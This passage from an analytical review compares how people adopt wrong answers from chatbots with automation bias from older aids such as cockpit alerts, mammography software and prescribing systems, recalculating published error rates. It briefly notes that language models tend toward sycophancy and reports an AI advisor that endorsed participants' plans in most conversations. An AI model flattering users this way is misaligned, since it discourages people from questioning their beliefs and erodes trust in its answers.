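The resemblance between a chatbot's right and wrong answers is a weaker reason to expect a difference from older aids than it first appears. In the prescribing experiment, a false alarm looked just like a valid one. Participants could identify it by checking the built-in drug reference, much as Skitka's participants could identify wrong instructions by checking the gauges. Chatbot users may be worse off mainly because they often have no such reference at hand. The participants in Study 1 had to rely on their own attempts at the puzzle or on finding a flaw in the explanation. An experiment could give people equally good means of checking a chatbot and an alert. If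 they then caught both kinds of error equally often, the resemblance between right and wrong answers would not distinguish chatbots from older aids.

The last premise is that talking to a machine invites social trust. Chatbots ask follow-up questions and express helpfulness and empathy, which according to Ibrahim and colleagues influences how competent and trustworthy people consider them. Models also tend to agree too readily with users (sycophancy), which can discourage people from questioning what they already believe. People also bring habits from human conversation, such as drawing conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, so a user might take the absence of a warning to mean that none is needed.

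There is little evidence that these cues cause people to accept errors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating language models as humanlike, describes the relationship between that tendency and trust as "not straightforward". It also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender. Such a test could compare a friendly chatbot with one that gives the same answers without greetings, follow-up questions or the word "I". If people adopted as many errors from the impersonal version, social trust would not be needed to explain the behaviour. As for sycophancy, the wrong answers in Study 1 probably matched what many participants already thought, but only because Shaw and Nave had chosen tempting errors, not because the chatbot adapted its answers to please participants.

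### Criticism of the surrender account

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) call Shaw and Nave's findings important and their evidence for surrender rigorous, but reject their theory. They favour a rival theory Chiriatti introduced, in which AI acts as a "System 0" that selects and arranges information before people start to think about it.

They argue that the idea of a third system contradicts itself, because people surrender to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to can't be one of the systems of their own mind. Shaw and Nave's paper contains a partial answer, since it places System 3 outside the brain from the start and describes it as "internalized in consequence", meaning that people build its output into their own thoughts and actions. That avoids the contradiction, but it also makes System 3 look more like an unusually influential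 source of advice than a new part of the mind.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also object that the theory assumes a person who faces a problem and decides to consult a chatbot. AI increasingly filters search results and frames people's options before they ask anything. Shaw had already acknowledged some limits of the experiments in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), calling the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". An AI system that offers conclusions unasked is closer to older aids such as cockpit alerts than the optional chatbot in Study 1 was.

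In the same interview, Shaw defended the use of a live, optional chatbot, telling Dolan that an experiment in which people choose for themselves if and when to ask an AI system differs from one that merely presents them with an imagined reply. This could also be a reason to discount Skitka's written scenarios, in which students showed almost no overall preference for the computer. Letting participants choose makes the experiment realistic, but it also makes the follow rate harder to interpret, because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't.

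The most important objection here is that surrender is not new. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues equate it with epistemic deference, which means accepting someone else's judgment without working through the reasons, as patients do with a doctor's diagnosis. They expect that "a confident human advisor giving the same answers" would produce much the same results as the chatbot. They argue that if AI is only faster and more available than human advisers, it differs from them only in degree, and psychology doesn't need a new system to explain that difference.

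They report no experiment that tests this prediction. Researchers could test it by repeating Study 1 with a person typing the replies. Some of the evidence that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite for their own theory also fits poorly with the objection. They describe experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which biased AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than other people did, and they suggest that a mechanism other than deference is responsible.

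Even if a human adviser produced the same results, chatbots could still differ from older decision aids. People may defer to anyone or anything that answers their questions in confident sentences, which a warning panel doesn't do. The objection also assumes that people readily defer to human advisers, but psychologists have generally found that people don't when asked to make their own estimate before hearing someone else's.

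## The view that people give advice too little weight

In most judge-advisor experiments, people give advice too little weight. After seeing someone else's estimate, they typically move less than halfway toward it, even when the advisor knows as much as they do. Researchers call this egocentric discounting.

### How far people move

Among the 30 students who dated historical events in Yaniv's first experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of them averaged less than 0.5. Their advisors, who were also students, were if anything slightly better informed. They were wrong by about 50 years on average, compared with about 56 for the students' own first estimates.

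Researchers usually compare such weights with 0.5, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose a tank holds 120 litres, and one person guesses 90 while another guesses 140. They are wrong by 30 and 20 litres, but the midpoint, 115, is wrong by only 5. If both guesses are too low or both too high, the midpoint's error is the average of their errors. Over many questions, a judge who can't tell which person knows more therefore does well to average the two guesses.

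Yaniv's students lost little accuracy by departing from this rule. They gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, but it still reduced their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. Adding the 0.17 shortfall to every weight would have made the final dates only 3 to 6 percent more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

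Yaniv's third experiment comes closest to testing planted errors. The computer made up advice by adding or subtracting years from a student's first estimate, so that half of the advice pointed away from the true date. Students gave this misleading advice average weights of 0.18 to 0.34, depending on how much they knew and how far the advice was from their estimate, and gave helpful advice 0.27 to 0.42. Discounting protected students from most of the harm, but they still moved roughly a quarter of the way toward the misleading advice.

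*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight given to advice was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), somewhat above the 0.3 that researchers had usually quoted. The true figure may be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights had never been published. Researchers also tend to record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises the average.

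The best predictor of how much weight people gave advice was how the experimenters described the advisor. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested the advice would be good. With neutral descriptions, the figure was 35 percent for questions with one correct answer and 55 percent for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Bailey and colleagues could determine how accurate the advice was for only 35 percent of the results, so they left accuracy out of their combined analysis. Their findings therefore don't show how people treat advice that is wrong.

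Bailey and colleagues wanted to quantify the findings reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006), and their analysis follows that review's framework. The framework separates "inputs", such as the judge's confidence and what the judge knows about the advisor, from the "process" of interaction between the two. Bailey and colleagues could not assess the process, because in most of the studies the advice was a number on a screen from an anonymous advisor. Chatbots differ from that kind of advisor mainly in how they interact, so the older averages provide little evidence about the effect of that difference.

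### Why people favour their own estimates

If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's, people with more reasons should discount it more. In the first experiment, the more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. In the second, the more knowledgeable students' weights fell from 0.33 for advice close to their own estimates to 0.17 for advice far from them. The less knowledgeable students hardly discounted advice, giving it weights of 0.44 to 0.53 regardless of distance. People often consult chatbots about subjects they know little about, and Yaniv's explanation predicts that they will show little resistance to advice on those subjects.

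Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their own answers beside those of supposed other participants and invited them to revise. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly switched the labels, so that the person's own first answer was labelled as the other participant's and a different number was labelled as the person's own.

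On some questions in four experiments, people were shown their own answers labelled as advice and a different number labelled as theirs. If people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them, they should have leaned toward the supposed advice. Most didn't notice the switch, and they still favoured the number labelled as theirs, giving their own answers average weights of only 0.22 to 0.39. On the other questions, the advice was the correct life expectancy, and it received even less weight, 0.16 to 0.23.

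People could instead have invented reasons for whichever number was labelled as their own. Trouche and colleagues therefore told participants in the last experiment to answer as quickly as possible, and they did not discount advice any less. However, they took 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 in an earlier experiment, and that may still have been enough time to think of a reason.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people have evolved to distrust what others tell them when it conflicts with what they already believe, because other people's interests rarely match their own. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues similarly that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice, but also live in a world where trusting too easily can seriously harm them. On this account, people discount advice by default, but stop doing so when they think the advisor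 is competent and honest, or when the advisor offers good arguments.

A chatbot can meet both conditions, since it may have a reputation for competence and usually gives reasons. Those reasons also remove some of the imbalance that Yaniv described. But bad reasons can count against a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justifications were bad. The explanations for discounting therefore don't imply that people will discount everything a chatbot tells them.

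### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

People can discount an algorithm's forecast as they would a stranger's advice. Yaniv describes a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people combined their own forecasts with a statistical one. They gave their own forecasts about twice as much weight as the statistical one.

Later researchers disagreed about whether people treat algorithms worse than human advisors. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) are usually cited for "algorithm aversion", in which people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes (described in Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*). *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking in health, adds that a machine's mistake damages trust more than an obvious mistake by a person. By contrast, Logg and colleagues (2019) reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that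 people may rely more on an algorithm than on other people when it seems suited to the task (described in Fu and Hanaki, 2024, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*).

How much weight people give advice seems to depend on the task. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) compared advice labelled as coming from AI with advice labelled as human. About 40 to 48 percent of responses changed after human advice, depending on the task. The AI label led to more changes when the questions concerned art, cities or census data, but fewer when people had to detect sarcasm. Fu and Hanaki cite Castelo and colleagues (2019), who found stronger aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones.

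Aversion and appreciation can coexist, because people may trust an algorithm until they catch it making a mistake. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described therefore does little to protect people from errors they don't notice. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants, for instance, seem not to have noticed the chatbot's errors. Aversion would matter more for someone who had already caught a chatbot making several mistakes.

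### Language models as advisors

Fu and Hanaki used the judge-advisor procedure with ChatGPT. They gave students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an early language model, and some partly by each. Students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an advisor's estimate, and answered again. In the main experiment, 87 students received advice from either ChatGPT or another student. Another 133 took part in 2025, when the researchers added linguists as advisors.

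In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After a first forecast, they saw advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, so the results show how people respond to the labels, not to the output of an AI system.

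| Experiment | Advisor named to participants | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023 and 2024 | ChatGPT | 0.59 |
| | Other students | 0.33 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | ChatGPT | 0.51 |
| | Students from earlier sessions | 0.32 |
| | Linguists | 0.55 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026 | Enterprise AI | 0.38 |
| | Personal AI | 0.41 |
| | Human expert | 0.44 |

The Osaka students discounted each other's advice about as much as Yaniv's students had, but they did not discount ChatGPT's. In the main experiment, the weight they gave ChatGPT's advice was significantly above 0.5, although its estimates were hardly better than their own. Both were wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. Because of this extra trust, students who received poor advice were less likely to improve their answers if it came from ChatGPT than if it came from a peer.

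Fu and Hanaki had told ChatGPT to reply with only a number, so fluent prose can't explain this trust. The students apparently responded to what they believed about ChatGPT, and they treated it much as they treated linguists. But participants in the 2025 sessions gave linguists' advice significantly more weight than ChatGPT's. They also gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than participants in the main experiment had, which Fu and Hanaki think may reflect changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text.

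In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, neither AI label received more weight than the human expert, at least by the averages in the table. Their main analysis gives different figures for the same rounds: 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. It finds the single weight that best fits everyone's revisions together, which for one advisor comes to:

pooled weight = sum of (gap × move) / sum of (gap²)

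The gap is the distance from the first forecast to the advice, and the move is how far the person shifts toward the advice. Suppose someone ignores advice that is 10 units away but moves 70 units toward advice that is 100 away. The individual weights are 0 and 0.7, which average 0.35. The pooled weight is (0 + 7,000) / (100 + 10,000), or about 0.69, because the larger gap accounts for nearly all of both sums. The higher pooled figures suggest that participants moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast, unlike Yaniv's knowledgeable students.

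The size of the weights and the ranking of the advisors both depend on the method of calculation, so this experiment doesn't settle which advisor people trust most. The pooled estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI. All participants met the advisors in the same order and on different tasks, so some of the differences between advisors may come from the tasks.

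In some rounds, participants saw both AI recommendations together and still gave their own first forecast about a third of the total weight. In others, they had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. With a four-character code, participants obtained the advice in 51 percent of rounds, and 20 of the 69 did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. A weight of advice describes only people who have seen the advice, so it can overstate the overall influence of advice that people can choose not to see.

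### Preferring AI advice without acting on it

Both experiments reduced the AI's advice to a number. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead let people discuss a decision at length. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another did so with a fellow participant, and a third received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

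Participants rated the AI advisor as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as better and more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each rating. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation on average, compared with 64.5 for a human advisor, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The two groups with advisors had stated a provisional amount beforehand, and this strongly predicted what they finally gave.

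The result doesn't show that people resisted the AI's advice, even though it looks like an extreme case of discounting. The AI endorsed the participant's plan, openly or implicitly, in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and it almost never challenged a plan outright. Participants whose plans were endorsed would donate the same amount whether they followed the advice or ignored it. When advisors named an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations.

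A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment can't measure whether people accept errors. It does show that people can rate one advisor much higher than another and still behave the same way. High ratings for chatbots are therefore weak evidence that people will adopt their mistakes.

### The effect of answering first

Findings in this tradition may differ from those in automation research because judges have already made up their minds when the advice arrives. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested what happens when people have no opinion of their own. They asked 67 students how many calories various foods contained. Half gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates, and answered again. The other half saw six estimates and only a letter in place of the food's name, so they had no basis for an estimate of their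 own.

Students who knew what the food was kept exactly their first estimate in 52.5 percent of cases. The "blindfolded" students, who did not, chose the first estimate on their list in only 12.3 percent of cases and weighted the six estimates more evenly. As a result, their average error was smaller, at 66 calories against 76, though they were less confident.

A second experiment tested whether writing down a first answer was necessary for this effect. Students saw the name of the food together with the six estimates, without first being asked for their own. Their average error was again 76 calories, and a new blindfolded group's was again 66. People seem to form a private estimate as soon as they read the question, and then favour the advice closest to it.

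Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reject the idea that people discount advice merely to stay consistent with what they have said. Their participants answered neutral questions in private and earned money for accuracy, so they had little reason to defend a first answer. A stated choice may have more influence in other tasks. Their paper cites an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which people who had first chosen one of three options made less use of other people's opinions. Fu and Hanaki describe a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues, who found that doctors diagnosed best when AI advice came after their own first diagnosis.

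This helps to explain why people often adopt a chatbot's errors when they consult it before forming a view. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, someone who can't remember the colour of a team's uniform in a film is in much the same position as the blindfolded students. They have no estimate of their own to protect, so a weight of advice near 0.3 is a poor guide to what they will do.

The explanation fits Shaw and Nave's puzzles less well, because most people think of an answer to them immediately. But the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the one they had already thought of, so people who stuck with their own answer and people who trusted the chatbot would both count as following it. To tell the two groups apart, an experimenter would need to record people's first answers or plant errors that few people would make on their own.

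### What an average weight can conceal

The two traditions can also both be right because an average weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that a typical person moves 30 percent of the way. Suppose ten judges each guess that a tank holds 100 litres, and an advisor wrongly says 200. If all ten move to 130, the average weight is 0.3 and nobody has adopted the error. If three switch to 200 and seven stay at 100, the average is still 0.3, but error adoption is 30 percent. In general:

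average weight = share of people who move × average weight among those who move

Real results fall between these extremes. Of the 450 answers in Yaniv's first experiment, 58 percent gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less, 20 percent a weight of about a half, and 22 percent a weight of 0.7 or more. The average of 0.27 combined many answers that barely moved toward the advice with a sizeable minority that moved most or all of the way. In Trouche and colleagues' last experiment, the average weight on the switched questions was 0.22, but the median was zero, so at least half of the participants ignored the supposed advice.

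The same influence can even have opposite effects on whether people revise an estimate and how far they revise it. Fu and Hanaki analysed the two steps separately and found that a larger gap between a student's estimate and the advice made the student more likely to revise, but students who revised then covered a smaller fraction of the gap. For a planted error, the first step may matter more, because many such errors can't be partly accepted. A pilot either shuts down an engine or leaves it running, and a person who abandons an answer to a puzzle usually has to adopt another one whole.

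Yaniv's students still moved a long way toward the advice in only 22 percent of their answers, while Skitka's students followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. The quality of the advice may explain part of the remaining difference, because Skitka's aid was nearly always right and Yaniv's students had no reason to think that their advisors knew more than they did.

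## Whether the published rates measure the same thing

The rates of 65 percent in Skitka's flight simulation, 64 percent in the prescribing experiment and 79.8 percent in Shaw and Nave's Study 1 can't be ranked as published. Shaw and Nave's chatbot figure drops to about 42 percent when it covers every wrong-answer trial, as the other two do. Only the prescribing experiment has a published rate for how often people make the same mistake without advice.

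Accuracy with and without wrong advice is a better basis for comparison, because the difference is the harm that the wrong advice did.

### What the chatbot's wrong answers cost

In Study 1, access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, or by about 27 points on the trials where people opened it. The second figure is valid only if people who left the chatbot closed did as well as they would have done without one.

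The trials on which the chatbot was right allow a partial check. In 1,000 of those trials, participants opened the chatbot on 544, followed it on 504, and answered correctly on 710. Anyone who rejected the chatbot's right answer was wrong, so the other 206 correct answers must have come from the 456 trials on which participants did not open it. They were therefore right on 45 percent of those trials, almost the same as the 45.8 percent for people who had no chatbot.

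Participants decided whether to open the chatbot before they could know what it would answer, so the closed trials should have gone about equally well in both cases. Applying the 45 percent to 1,000 wrong-answer trials gives this breakdown:

| Chatbot set to be wrong | Trials | Right answers expected without a chatbot | Right answers with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left closed | 472 | 213 | 213 |
| Opened | 528 | 245 | 102 |
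| All | 1,000 | 458 | 315 |

On the opened trials, accuracy fell from about 46 percent to about 19 percent. Participants got 426 of these trials wrong, but they would have got about two-thirds as many (283) wrong without any help, because the planted answer was the one that intuition suggests. The 79.8 percent follow rate attributes nearly all the mistakes to the chatbot.

The close match between 45 and 45.8 percent supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since two opposing influences could have cancelled out. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking (those high in "need for cognition") opened the chatbot less often and were more accurate when it was wrong. If they account for many of the closed trials, those trials should have gone better than average. They didn't, and the reason may be that having a chatbot nearby made people try less hard even when they left it closed. Some of the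 loss would then have occurred in the closed trials, and 27 points would be too high an estimate for the opened ones.

A summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the effect of having access to a chatbot as the effect of using it. It gives a gain of 25 points "when participants consulted the AI and it was correct", but that figure covers every trial on which people could have consulted the chatbot, including the 46 percent on which they didn't. On the same assumption as before, opening a chatbot that was right raised accuracy from about 46 percent to 93 percent, a gain of some 46 points. The summary's figure for the harm, a loss of 15 points, is too low for the same reason.

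The 65 percent in the flight simulation cannot be recalculated in the same way because there is no baseline for commission errors. Counting how often unaided students pressed the wrong button at the same moments would have provided one. That baseline would probably have been low, like the one for false alarms in the prescribing experiment. If so, the flight simulation's terse messages changed more decisions than the chatbot did, even though 65 percent is lower than the chatbot's headline rate.

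### Right answers lost after a search

Other published rates understate a source's influence. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) had clinicians answer typical clinical questions before and after using an online retrieval system that predated chatbots. Seven percent of the answers went from right to wrong.

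McKibbon and Fridsma ran a smaller study in 2006, which Preddie (2008) summarises in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*. Primary care physicians answered 23 multiple-choice questions, then each chose two to look up in any electronic sources they liked. They spent about 13 minutes searching for both answers. Of the 46 answers they looked up, five (11 percent) went from right to wrong.

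The rates of 7 and 11 percent, which seem negligible beside 80 percent, are shares of all answers, including those that were wrong from the start and so could not change from right to wrong. In the 2005 study, 21 percent of answers were right and stayed right, so clinicians abandoned 7 of every 28 right answers, or a quarter. In the 2006 study, 18 of the 46 answers were right before the search, and five of those 18, or 28 percent, were lost.

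These converted figures don't measure error adoption, because the researchers planted no errors and a physician can misread correct material found in a search. McKibbon and Fridsma suggested poor choice of resources, ineffective searching, lack of time and automation bias as possible reasons for the losses.

People also change their minds without help, and McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) measured how often in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*. In their experiment, 110 primary care physicians answered 14 yes-or-no questions, mostly about treatments. The researchers then picked four of the questions for each physician, two answered correctly and two incorrectly, without revealing which were which. The physicians searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for evidence on those four and then answered all 14 again.

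About 9 percent of the answers went from right to wrong after a search, compared with 4 percent when physicians answered a question twice without searching. On one of the unsearched questions, whether treating gum disease in pregnant women reduces the risk of preterm delivery, 10 of 77 answers went from right to wrong.

The denominators differ here too, because half of the searched answers were initially correct, compared with about two-thirds of the unsearched ones. Physicians abandoned 41 of 222 initially correct answers (18 percent) after searching and 44 of 746 (6 percent) without searching. Searching therefore accounts for a loss of about 13 percentage points, more than the 9 percent suggested by the abstract and less than the 18 percent obtained by changing only the denominator.

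By the same conversion, participants in Study 1 lost 143 of 245 right answers on the opened trials, or 58 percent. That is two or three times the loss in the physicians' studies, but the gap can't be attributed to chatbots, because the chatbot was wrong on all of those trials, while the physicians' searches often led them to the right answer. In the 2005 study, 33 percent of all answers went from wrong to right. In McKibbon and colleagues' experiment, searching raised accuracy from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

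### Accuracy with and without wrong advice

Two more experiments with older aids allow a direct comparison. The first used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms to help readers notice signs of cancer they might otherwise miss. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 professional film readers examine 60 cases with the software's output. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen these so that the software missed 20 of them, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong areas.

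Readers using the software recalled just 52 percent of the cancers for further tests, which surprised the researchers. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might have been nearly impossible to see, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. The cancers were hard to see. Where the software had marked nothing, readers without it caught 46 percent of cancers, but readers with it caught 21 percent. Where it had marked the wrong areas, readers without it caught 66 percent and readers with it caught 53 percent.

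The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, the most highly qualified group, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. If radiologists find more cancers than other readers, the comparison understates the harm from the aid.

The second experiment, reported in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), simulated a military command post. Eighteen people identified enemy targets and chose units to engage them, with and without automated support. They made the right decision 89 percent of the time without support and 70 percent of the time when the automation was wrong.

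The table below compares these results with earlier ones that have an unaided baseline. It leaves out the cockpit checklist experiment because pilots in its comparison group had a paper checklist. The last column divides the points lost by the unaided accuracy, since people who are seldom right without help have fewer right answers to lose.

| Experiment | Error | Right without advice | Right when the aid failed | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
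|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, unannounced events | Omission | 97% | 59% | 38 | 39% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, no marks | Omission | 46% | 21% | 25 | 54% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, marks in the wrong place | Omission | 66% | 53% | 13 | 20% |
| Lyell and colleagues, missed dangerous drugs | Omission | 51% | 22% | 29 | 56% |
| Lyell and colleagues, false alarms | Commission | 93% | 36% | 57 | 61% |
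| Electrocardiogram study in Goddard's review | Commission | 30% | 13% | 17 | 57% |
| Rovira and colleagues | Commission | 89% | 70% | 19 | 21% |
| Shaw and Nave, all trials with access | Commission | 46% | 32% | 14 | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, opened trials (estimated) | Commission | 46% | 19% | 27 | 58% |

For the electrocardiograms, "right" means the reader avoided the particular mistake in the computer's report. In the first row, Skitka's own discussion gives the aided figure as 65 percent, but the reported average of 2.44 misses in six events is equivalent to 59 percent right.

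The chatbot's effect falls within the range of the older results by either calculation. Errors from older aids lowered people's accuracy by 13 to 57 points, while the chatbot's errors lowered it by 14 points across trials with access, or about 27 across trials on which people used it. Older aids lost people 20 to 61 percent of their right answers, and both chatbot figures are within that range too. The 79.8 percent follow rate, though high, is therefore not evidence that chatbots do more damage than older aids when they are wrong.

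The overlap also doesn't show that the two kinds of aid are equivalent. One prescribing program produced losses of 29 and 57 points in the same students, depending on the kind of failure. With that much variation within one experiment, people could accept chatbot errors considerably more or less readily than errors from older aids, and the table would not show it. Some rows are also imprecise. The 17-point electrocardiogram result comes from 120 readings, so chance alone could have moved it by about 14 points in either direction.

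The chatbot's errors were all commission errors, and the table has only three older results of that type, with losses of 17, 19 and 57 points. A chatbot could also cause omission errors. For example, someone might ask for the risks of a medicine and overlook one that the chatbot left out, but Study 1 included no question of that kind. The table omits Marcoccia and colleagues' chatbot experiment because its participants could answer "I don't know", and a single accuracy figure would not separate wrong answers from missing ones.

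The comparison also depends on which chatbot row the reader uses. The older aids showed their output to everyone, so the closest match is the opened trials, where people saw the chatbot's answer. The match is imperfect because these people chose to open it. For someone deciding whether to install a chatbot, the 14-point figure is the relevant one, because it also includes trials where people chose not to open it.

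### When following advice is reasonable

Even a good measure of harm doesn't measure how credulous people are, because anyone who follows a source that is usually right will sometimes be wrong along with it. Whether following it was poor judgment or bad luck depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time.

A sensible standard concerns only disagreements, since people who agree with an adviser have nothing to decide. It is reasonable to follow advice when the adviser is likelier to be right than oneself, given that the two disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the person's own answer is right and *a* the probability that the adviser's is. If their errors are independent:

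chance that only the adviser is right = *a* × (1 − *p*)

chance that only the person is right = *p* × (1 − *a*)

When a decision aid and another source disagree about which of two options is correct, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. In one version of Skitka's airliner scenario, the flight computer was right 90 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent, and they disagreed about which of two engines to shut down. The chance that only the computer was right is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The chance that only the gauges were right is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Given the disagreement, the probability that the computer was right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent.

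Most students made choices that fit this standard. They went with the more reliable source, whether or not it was the computer and no matter how far away the nearest airport was. People can evidently apply the standard when they are given the probabilities.

Shaw and Nave's participants had no such figures. The chatbot was right half the time, and people working alone were right 46 percent of the time. Suppose that everyone who got a puzzle wrong gave the intuitive answer, which was also the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. A participant and the chatbot would then disagree only when exactly one of them was right. Only the chatbot would be right 27 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.54), and only the participant 23 percent of the time (0.46 × 0.5). The chatbot would therefore be right in 54 percent of disagreements, and an average participant who knew how the experiment worked would have had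 a slight reason to prefer its answer to their own.

Participants who didn't know the error rate had a stronger reason to follow the chatbot's advice. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right on 90 percent of such puzzles would, by the same calculation, expect it to be right in 91 percent of disagreements. Planting errors on half the trials lets researchers collect many examples of people following wrong advice, but it also penalises a habit of deferring to the chatbot that may serve the same people well with an ordinary one.

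This defence has limits, because *p* is the probability that this particular answer is right after whatever checking the person has done, so it can vary for the same person. In the kettle puzzle, someone who has confirmed that 42 and 2 add up to 44 and differ by 40 can be practically certain that the mug costs 2 dollars, and should reject the chatbot's answer of 4 dollars, however good the chatbot's record is.

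The standard also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If giving a patient a dangerous drug would do nine times as much harm as withholding a safe one, withholding the drug is the better choice whenever the alert has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. Following some of the false alarms in the prescribing experiment could therefore have been prudent, as could the pilots' decision to shut down an engine that was reportedly on fire. This reasoning doesn't apply to the puzzles, because a wrong answer counted the same whether it came from the chatbot or the participant.

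People can also rely on an aid to a sensible degree and still make errors because researchers have changed it. The readers who used Alberdi and colleagues' software knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had missed between 27 and 35 percent of the cancers in each set. In the new set it missed two-thirds. The researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers about the same so that readers would not notice the decline and adjust. Readers who trusted the software as much as it had deserved in the earlier trial would therefore have trusted it too much here. Still, they were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks. If they had done this thoroughly and kept to their first impressions, blank output could not have caused the 25-point drop.

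### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, question whether missed failures show poor judgment. A person who monitors several instruments can look at only one at a time, so the best strategy is to look often at instruments that fail often and seldom at reliable ones. But even a person who follows this strategy perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable instrument fails. Missing that failure doesn't show that the person was complacent.

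On this argument, researchers who want to demonstrate complacency have to work out how often an ideal monitor would check each source, then measure whether people check it less often. Counting errors isn't enough, even with an unaided baseline for comparison. The baseline shows that the aid caused the errors, but an ideal monitor with an aid would also make some errors that people without one avoid.

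The reasoning extends to commission errors. A check is worthwhile when:

chance that the instruction is wrong × loss from following it > cost of checking

In the flight simulation, 6 percent of instructions were wrong, so checking each one would have been worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong instruction was at least about 17 times the burden of a check. Skitka assigned no value to either, so there is no way to tell whether following 65 percent of the wrong instructions was excessive.

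Some evidence suggests that students adjusted to how reliable they thought the aid was. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who estimated that a higher share of the instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), as an ideal monitor would. But the report's text describes the opposite result, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, so the point remains uncertain.

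Under Moray and Inagaki's argument, people can be excused for not checking advice, but not for following advice they have checked and seen to be wrong. The argument is also weaker when someone has already decided whether checking is worth the effort. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, some students were told to verify every message, yet they still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, or 55 percent. The medical students had similar instructions and no moving target to track. For them, checking required little more than opening the drug reference.

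For chatbots, the objection is more about effort than divided attention. Participants in Study 1 had nothing else on the screen to monitor, but solving a puzzle takes time and concentration, and the reward for a correct answer may not justify the effort. To meet Moray and Inagaki's demand, Shaw and Nave would have needed to record whether people checked the chatbot's answer and say how much checking was worthwhile.

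### Where the contrary evidence has to come from

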